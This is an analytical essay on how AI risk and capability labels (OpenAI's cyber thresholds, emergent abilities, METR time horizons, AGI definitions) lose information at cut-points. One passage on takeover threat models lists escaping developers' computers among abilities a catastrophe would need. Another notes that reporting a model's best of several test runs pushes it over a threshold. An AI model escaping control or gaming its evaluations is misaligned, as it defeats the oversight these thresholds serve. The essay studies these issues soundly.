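# Binary and tiered labels for AI risk and capability: where fixed categories fail and where a fixed line is needed

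## What goes wrong when a continuous property is sorted into categories

Companies and governments sort AI models and their uses into categories of capability and risk, although most of these capabilities and risks vary by degree. Some schemes have two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Others have tiers, a small number of ordered categories. OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models against two levels, High and Critical, and the European Union's AI Act ranges from minimal-risk uses to prohibited ones. A label can determine whether a company releases a model, who can use it, and which safeguards the company must have ready, such as access limits, filters, and protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

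OpenAI placed two successive coding models on opposite sides of a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a developer says that a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, roughly, if it can by itself either run a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target or find and exploit serious software flaws. In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, the safety document for the earlier model, OpenAI rated it very capable in cybersecurity but short of High. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the successor as High and switched on extra safeguards.

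The two models did equally well on professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, where the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the newer model scored 90% and the older 87%. On Cyber Range, which simulates attacks on an entire network, the newer model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the older one 8. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, the newer model scored 86% on network attacks and the older one 68%, but they were close on vulnerability research (72% for the newer, 75% for the older) and evading detection (53% and 52%). The labels alone don't show that the models were within three points of each other on four of the six tests, but 27 and 18 points apart on the two that involve networks.

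### Three faults

A category can be too loosely defined to apply. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, had a fairly precise numerical definition but no explanation of how to measure it. The others had no numbers. Loose wording also makes forecasts less useful. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that a predicted date for crossing a threshold is meaningful only if people could check whether the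 crossing has happened and compare the observations along the way.

Categories also fail when an item fits several of them, or none. *How not to create a classification system* uses the example of a Chinese encyclopaedia invented by Jorge Luis Borges, whose categories of animals include stray dogs and those that look like flies from a long way off. A stray dog on a distant hill belongs in both. The platypus looks like a mammal but lays eggs, and astronomers created a new category, the dwarf planet, when they could no longer count Pluto as a planet. *Categorization and What's In a Name* (2024) concludes from such cases that there is often no objectively correct set of categories, only trade-offs between precision and usefulness. In AI, the standard example is the dual-use request. Defenders and attackers scan networks for weaknesses with the same tools, so a scheme with one category for defence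 and one for attack has to put the scan in both.

The most important fault here is binning, which means dividing a continuous quantity into bins. The value that separates two bins is called the cut-point, and replacing the measurement with one of just two labels is called dichotomising. A binned category can be clear. If a score of 60 or more counts as High, every model with a score has exactly one label. But a model scoring 60 then gets the same label as one scoring 95 and a different label from one scoring 59.

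Making a vague definition precise often means sorting a continuous property into categories, since the quickest way to pin down a word like "significantly" is to name a number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the same company thresholds both for wording vague enough that its meaning can shift as models improve and for being treated by developers as strict yes-or-no points, with a model risky above the line and safe below it. The paper favours attaching probabilities to a range of outcomes. That would keep the precision without implying that risk begins at the cutoff, though someone must still decide which probability is too high.

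### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case is one that a category's definition neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases, using the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. If his mother can't tell by looking at him, she can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves doubt, she can check a weight-for-height chart, which has gaps too. The boy is only a relative borderline case if some further method could settle the question. He is an absolute one if no possible inquiry could settle it, because the uncertainty then comes from the word "obese" rather than from a lack of knowledge about him.

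The distinction is useful to people who test AI. If they cannot tell whether a model meets a threshold because they have run too few trials, they should run more. But when they know in detail what the model can do and still cannot say whether its help is "significant", more trials will not settle the question, and somebody has to decide what the word will mean.

The sorites paradox, named from the Greek *soros*, a heap, is the old puzzle behind absolute borderline cases. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand does not make a heap. Adding a single grain seems too small a change to make one, so two grains do not make a heap either, and neither do three. Each step looks harmless, but enough of them lead to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also runs backwards. If removing one grain never stops a heap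 from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs an ordered series of values, only slight differences between neighbours, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. Test scores meet all three conditions when the word is "harmless". So do training compute, hours of autonomous work, and most other quantities people use to rank models.

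Philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Epistemicists hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains but that we can't know the number, a view that even its defenders find counterintuitive. Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making "heap" precise, and count a sentence as true only if it is true on every one of them. Each way sets the boundary at an exact grain, but the grain differs from one way to the next. A safety team can't derive a cut-point from either theory, but supervaluationism offers a sensible way to think about a stipulated one, as one acceptable way among several of making the category precise. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether 60 is the true start of High. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such choices by their simplicity, by how much existing usage they preserve, and by how fruitful they are.

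Adding a middle category replaces one blurred boundary with two. Twilight sits between day and night, for example, but nobody can say to the second when it begins or ends.

### The continuum fallacy

The opposite mistake, called the continuum fallacy, is to conclude that two things don't differ because there is no sharp boundary between them. An early version appears in the *Prose Edda*, a medieval Icelandic work on Norse myth. The trickster god Loki bets his head with a dwarf and loses. When the dwarf comes to collect, Loki agrees that he owes the head but argues that he never wagered any part of his neck. Because nobody can agree exactly where the head ends and the neck begins, Loki keeps both.

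Day and night differ, although the light does not visibly change from one minute to the next. The fallacy is to conclude that because no single step matters, no number of steps matters. This is the sorites argument again, except that the speaker accepts the absurd conclusion. People often commit this fallacy about AI when they argue that talk of dangerous models is empty because nobody can name the score at which a model becomes dangerous. A model that breaks into 12 of 15 simulated networks is more useful to a criminal than one that breaks into none, even if people disagree about a model that breaks into six.

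People can also commit the fallacy without noticing, even if they would reject it if someone stated it outright. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives the case of a dieter who does not care at all about the difference that one chocolate will make. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one is in the same position. Each release looks like a small step, but the steps can add up to a large one that nobody decided to take.

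### What a split throws away

Statisticians have put a price on dichotomising. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, asked what happens to the correlation between two normally distributed variables when a researcher splits one of them into "high" and "low". The correlation shrinks by a factor that depends only on where the cut falls:

e = h / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of cases on one side of the cut, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. For a split at the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, which gives e = 0.798. A correlation of 0.40 drops to about 0.32. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so explained variance falls to 0.798², or about 64%, of its original value.

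Splitting a score in two loses more information the further the cut is from the mean. Researchers sometimes cut at one standard deviation above the mean, hoping to isolate the clear-cut cases. This multiplies the correlation by 0.662, so only 44% of the explained variance remains. At 1.5 standard deviations, 27% remains. Labels for dangerous AI usually target the upper end of the range, where a two-way label keeps the least of the score's predictive power.

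Cohen also expressed the loss in wasted data. With 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the relation. A median split lowers the chance to 57%, the same as for an unsplit study with 50 cases, so the split in effect discards 30 of the 80. Cohen called it a misconception to defend the practice, as some researchers do, by saying that a scale is too crude for fine distinctions, because the split adds a new error to the original measurement error. His figures assume normal distributions, and he put the factors for real data at 1% to 15% higher. He allowed an exception for cases where the outcome jumps at some value. If a model's usefulness to attackers jumped at a certain score, a cut there would lose little information. But the jump has to be shown for each ability, which can't be done with a two-way label.

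Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, described the same habit in medical research. A median split, they wrote, loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. It also makes very similar patients just either side of the cut-point look very different, groups together patients whose risks vary widely, and hides any curve in the relation between measurement and outcome. In their example, a prognostic model for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, explained 31% more of the variability when it used patients' bilirubin level as a continuous number than when it split the level at the median. Using four or five groups instead of two can keep the loss of information quite small. They warned most strongly against trying several cut-points and keeping the one with the most convincing result, which exaggerates the difference between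 the groups and often produces a spurious finding.

Medicine still uses categories, for decent reasons. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a set of recommendations for a large German health study, lists their advantages as ease of communication and comparison with earlier work that used the same cut-points, and their drawbacks as lost information and biologically implausible jumps. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study from a coronary care unit, defends cut-offs chosen in advance on clinical grounds, because a continuous model fitted to only a few bad outcomes can be unstable. That defence probably also applies to the worst AI risks, where there are too few recorded disasters to fit a curve from test score to harm, but it covers only cut-offs fixed before anyone has seen the results.

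### Measurement error near the line

Those losses would occur even with a perfect test. Real tests add noise, which can determine the label near a cut-point.

Suppose a developer labels a model High if it scores 60 or more out of 100. Suppose also that a model's results scatter around its true score, the average it would get over endless repetitions, in a bell curve with a standard error of 4 points. A model whose true score is 58 sits half a standard error below the line, and it will test above the line about 31% of the time. A model at 50 sits two and a half standard errors below and gets over about 0.6% of the time. In general, for a true score t, a cut-point c and a standard error s,

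P(the model tests above the line) = 1 − Φ((c − t) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| True score | Chance of testing above 60 | Chance that two tests give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 54 | 7% | 12% |
| 58 | 31% | 43% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 62 | 69% | 43% |
| 66 | 93% | 12% |

If danger started at exactly 60, the model at 58 would yield a false positive (a harmless thing labelled harmful) in 31% of tests, and the model at 62 would yield a false negative (a harmful thing labelled harmless) equally often. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard error and reduces both rates to 16%, but averaging does not help for a model exactly at 60. If a developer instead tests the model at 58 three times and reports the best score, that score will be above 60 about 67% of the time.

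The two Codex models show how small the gaps can be. OpenAI said it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked operational consistency, which OpenAI tests with CVE-Bench. The two models' scores on that test differed by three percentage points, or about three of the 102 runs (34 challenges, three runs each). OpenAI also considered other evidence in choosing the label.

Sometimes the cut-point itself is uncertain, because people disagree about where it belongs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* models the word "tall" with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then counts as tall on 84% of thresholds. The curve has the same shape as the one for test scores, but here the height is known exactly and only the threshold is uncertain. When the test score and the cut-point are both uncertain, and independently so,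 s in the formula becomes the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. A standard error of 4 in the test and a standard deviation of 3 in the cut-point combine to 5, and the chance for the model at 50 rises from 0.6% to 2.3%.

The formula leaves out bias. A test measures only a proxy for the property one cares about, and it can be off in the same direction every time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that tests often understate what a model can do for determined attackers who combine it with their own tools. If a test reads five points low, a model that belongs at 63 will average 58, and more than two thirds of tests will put it below the line.

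### Measurement, description and decision

A single label is often used to report a measurement, describe a model, and announce a decision about it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these three did not match. The model's scores passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI said only that it lacked "definitive evidence" of High capability. It regarded good results on those tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the model had solved none of the challenges in a harder set that Irregular built around multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still treated the model as High, as a precaution, because it could not rule out High capability.

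For a different risk, AI that improves AI, OpenAI did report a rule-out, meaning it found that the model is clearly below the threshold. Readers who see only the label "High" may think a capability was confirmed when the label was applied as a precaution, and they may take "not High" to mean "harmless", which OpenAI never claimed of GPT-5.2-Codex.

Keeping the three apart removes much of the apparent conflict between graded facts and fixed lines. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, treats categories as necessary for decisions but not for data analysis. Blood pressure varies continuously, but a doctor either prescribes a drug for it or does not. Likewise, a company cannot partly release a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them keeps them. Other decisions allow degrees. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave logged-in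 users the model's cybersecurity abilities by default, asked frequent users of the riskier functions to prove their identity, and routed some high-risk traffic to a weaker model.

Even when a decision must be yes or no, the developer can keep the score and its margin of error, and apply a threshold only when making the decision. The right threshold depends on how harmful a false positive is compared with a false negative, so two people who agree on every measurement may still have good reason to choose different thresholds.

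## Pass or fail scoring and the appearance of sudden abilities

Most test scores are built from yes-or-no labels before anyone compares them with a threshold. A model that scores 87% has passed some questions and failed others, and the people who wrote the test decided what counted as a pass. If they give no credit for nearly right answers, a model's score can stay near zero for a long time while the model improves, then rise sharply. Researchers have argued since 2022 over how far this explains why some abilities of large language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get bigger.

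### Eight tasks with a jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test results against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They showed eight tasks, across five families of models, where models did no better than guessing until training compute reached a certain level, and then did much better.

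One of the eight was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute rose by several factors of ten, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters (weights). Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and no major change of design.

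If dangerous abilities appear suddenly, a developer could test one model and find none, only for the next model to far exceed a capability threshold. Model size would not reliably predict when this happens. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

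### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the model passes only when all ten are right, its pass rate is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
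| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily with p, while the last column hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. One more percentage point of reliability on each step adds about 0.02 percentage points to the pass rate when p is 0.5 and about 6 when p is 0.95. Nothing special happens to the model as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, but someone who saw only the pass rate would think it had just learned to do the task.

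A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If p is 0.5 and the test has 100 tasks, the model has about a 91% chance of failing all of them. The tester then records a zero, although the model gets half of the steps right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came about like this. A language model writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and its average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as models grow. If a right answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, then approximately

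share of answers exactly right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

The second quantity falls in a straight line as p rises, while the first bends as shown in the table. The three researchers admitted that errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, but their calculated curves looked much like the published ones.

### The same answers, scored differently

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for a perfect answer, accuracy jumped as model size increased on answers four or five digits long. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens a person would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with size. They also repeated the all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions, and even the smallest models,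 which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, or rules for turning answers into a score, and possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of them. In a list of claimed jumps compiled by hand, more than 92% came from two metrics. One gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the other only if the model's text matches the right answer exactly.

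The 92% figure is a share of claims, so it would be less striking if most tasks used those two metrics. But BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, which makes the lack of jumps under other metrics harder to attribute to how rarely those metrics are used. A few jumps would also appear by chance among tens of thousands of combinations of task, metric and model family. Altman and Royston had warned medical researchers that trying one cut-point after another can produce chance findings in the same way.

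Schaeffer and colleagues provided the most direct evidence by creating sudden jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then dichotomised the results, counting an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. With some cutoffs, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The researchers concluded that scoring had created some of the emergent abilities reported in language models, but they did not rule out real ones.

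### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already written that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to pick one of several options, so a long chain of steps can't be the cause. Schaeffer's group answered that picking an option is still scored as all or nothing. A model's answer can change from wrong to right when its confidence in the right option rises from 24% to 26%.

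Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested that answer. They compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and gave them 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of maths word problems), the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size, and then began to improve.

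The researchers then rescored the exam questions with two metrics that give partial credit. The first, the probability that the model assigned to the right option, began to rise at the same loss as before. The second was the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. LaMDA's jumps had vanished when Schaeffer's group used this metric. Du and colleagues found that it did improve before the threshold, but they argued that the improvement did not reflect knowledge. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75 without any knowledge of the answer, and a model that gives a wrong option 100% scores 2, so a bad model can improve its score a lot just by spreading its probabilities more evenly. No model scored better than 0.75 until the loss reached 2.2.

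This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, at least on exam questions (the maths problems had only all-or-nothing scores). But from that point, performance rises gradually above chance rather than jumping. A developer could not predict the rise by extrapolating from weaker models, but could see it begin by testing often enough. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

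The dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested. The argument over artificial cut-points also depends partly on a cut-point in how researchers identify jumps. To find possible jumps in BIG-Bench, Schaeffer's group used an emergence score, which compares the total change in performance across model sizes with the typical change from one size to the next. The score is high when one or two steps account for most of the gain. Since it varies by degree, somebody has to choose how high it must be before an ability counts as emergent.

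### Gradual progress and sudden danger

Even if every jump came from the scoring, some would still matter, because some tasks are useless until they are complete. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive, and a burglar who gets past every lock but the last steals nothing. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, and a jump in the score is a jump in what the model can be used for. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. The pass rate is better for judging what a model can do for its user today, although partial credit is better for forecasting.

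Some people who worry about AI takeover use the same arithmetic to argue that steady progress is no protection against sudden danger. They often cite chess, where engines have gained roughly 50 rating points a year for decades. Under the standard rating formula, an engine rated 250 points below a grandmaster can expect to score 19% in a match. At that steady rate of improvement, it draws level after five years and can expect to score 81% after ten, so the grandmaster goes from usually winning to usually losing.

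The effect is stronger if a catastrophe requires several abilities at once, such as escaping from the developer's computers, persuading people, designing a virus and doing AI research. If a system succeeds at each of these four half the time, independently, it succeeds at all of them 6% of the time. If it succeeds at each 90% of the time, that rises to 66%.

Both calculations give a steep slope, which feels more sudden the faster the underlying ability grows. In chess the change took about a decade, so anyone who followed the ratings could see it coming. People who track AI systems step by step should also get some warning, though they may not know when the change will come. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks with a smoother measure and found improvement in small models whose pass rates were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the pass rates would rise.

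A low pass rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying after a failure. A model that completes an attack 0.1% of the time looks harmless on a test with one try per task. But an attacker who can run it 1,000 times, at no cost and without the victim noticing, has about a 63% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent. If one failed try alerts the victim, even a model with a 35% pass rate may be of little use. Whether a model "can" carry out the attack therefore depends on both the model and the success rate the attacker needs.

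### How often is often enough?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, defines its best-known measure, the time horizon, by a chosen success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's results to estimate its chance of success on tasks of each length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which that curve gives the model a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

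On this measure, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its numbers from METR's data file, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and around 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6.

The 80% horizon is always much shorter, and Metavert considers it more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. In a simple model, an AI system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it completes half of all tasks that take a person 4.9 hours, its horizon is about 95 minutes at 80% success, 45 minutes at 90%, and only 4 minutes at 99%. These figures are illustrative, because the real curve has a different shape. A manager who wants a rough draft and one who wants unchecked work could give very different answers about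 the longest task the same system can do.

The measurements are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the measurement could not settle whether a rule for models with a horizon of eight hours or more applied to it. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) wrote in January that even an enlarged task set had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models, and in its February 2026 progress report it described that set as nearly saturated. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably too capable for the test to tell them apart.

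Easy questions raise the same issue of how often a model has to succeed. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any easy question correctly on one try, and its mistakes are independent. It will answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time. The drop is smaller if its mistakes cluster on the same few questions. The 97% figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a question once, but a company that plans to run a model unattended thousands of times should care more about the 86%.

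### One model, two scores

Test scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%, according to figures from the test's makers that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

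ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted set-ups using an earlier version of the model. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapted one. On its low reasoning setting, the gap was far larger, at 17.5% against 98.0%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score alongside a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

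GPT-6 Astra would fail with one set-up and pass with the other at any pass mark between 63% and 99%. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted one is better for judging danger, since a capable attacker will not choose software that makes the model perform worse.

The same test offers some evidence that sudden changes can be real. ARC Prize counts the moves a player needs, which is a graded measure, and had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could solve. Instead it found a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game works. The comparison covers only levels the model completed, so it leaves out cases where the model only partly understood the game.

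ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with a label for each set-up. It can't do the same with prize money, because a team either wins it or doesn't. In its contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning line was 85%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams crossed it, with a top score of 91.25%. The teams knew the threshold beforehand, and the judges did not have to decide afterwards whose reasoning was good enough.

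## "AGI" as a yes-or-no label

The "AGI" in ARC-AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work, not only at one task such as chess. People usually speak of AGI as having either arrived or not. The label reduces a model's results in maths, memory, vision, office work and other areas to a single yes or no. To apply it, someone has to choose which abilities count, how good a model must be at each, and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

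### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". This definition excludes physical skills, and it excludes economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

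Suppose a model does most paid work better than people do, but it keeps no memory from one day to the next and needs far more practice than a person to learn a new game. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by the other two.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tried something similar with real systems, testing the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological tests or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how far AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

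### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years the label had legal force. Microsoft became OpenAI's main commercial partner in 2019, and under a clause in their agreements Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. As Willison points out, a contract like that needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a dollar figure, the test would have required judgment, because someone would have had to forecast whether the systems could earn that much.

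OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms in October 2025 to require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This dealt with a conflict of interest, since a declaration would help end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The announcement did not define AGI, and in February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

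Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

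The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Brockman ended the briefing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Journalists disagreed about whose claim it was. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6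 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI.

Plenty of evidence supported Brockman's view. Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up, and it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. Astra had also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

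ARC Prize nonetheless said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It had said at the test's launch that a full score would not be proof, and the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, was impressed but unconvinced. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the robustness of Astra's abilities the key question and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024.

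OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and has a test of such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that the launch materials gave no GDPval result.

Even whether a system is "better than people" depends on which people it is compared with. TechRepublic gives the average human tester's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 48%, while ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games. Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard set-up is above the average tester's but below what people can achieve collectively.

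The choice of test also affects whether Astra looks like a turning point. ARC Prize saw a step change in its results. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scores 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7, according to OpenAI's launch table. Someone who judges generality by that index has little reason to draw the AGI line between Sol and Astra, and no reason to call Astra AGI without also calling Fable AGI.

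A GDPval score would help anyone who accepts OpenAI's definition of AGI judge whether a system meets it, but it would not persuade someone who thinks a generally intelligent system must keep learning from experience. Aguilera Briones recalls a similar dispute in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model could do but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

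The disagreement is deeper than the one over how many grains of sand make a heap, because people don't agree on what to measure. It arises only for models that meet some definitions and fail others. A system that did most paid work better than people, matched a well-educated adult in every mental ability and learned new skills as efficiently as a person would meet all three definitions. Safety decisions don't have to wait for agreement. For example, OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating without first deciding whether it was AGI.

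### Levels and percentages

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no label with a scale that rates systems by how broad their abilities are and how well they perform. Systems at the lowest level of AGI, Emerging, do about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent systems do at least as well as the median skilled adult. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and systems at the top level outperform everyone. The paper placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging, as Aguilera Briones recounts. It placed no public system at Competent, the level Morris and colleagues thought was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

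With these levels, someone can call a model general without calling it equal to people. But the levels also bring back the problems of binning. For example, a model at the 99th percentile in maths and the 10th in planning has no obvious level until someone decides how to combine the two.

The names of levels can also mislead. Google DeepMind's Competent level requires the skill of a typical trained adult across most mental tasks. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, also calls the first stage of its definition "competent AGI" and concludes that this stage is now arriving. But Forrester's version only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is narrow for something called general.

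Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. They divide intelligence into ten domains that count for 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
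| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
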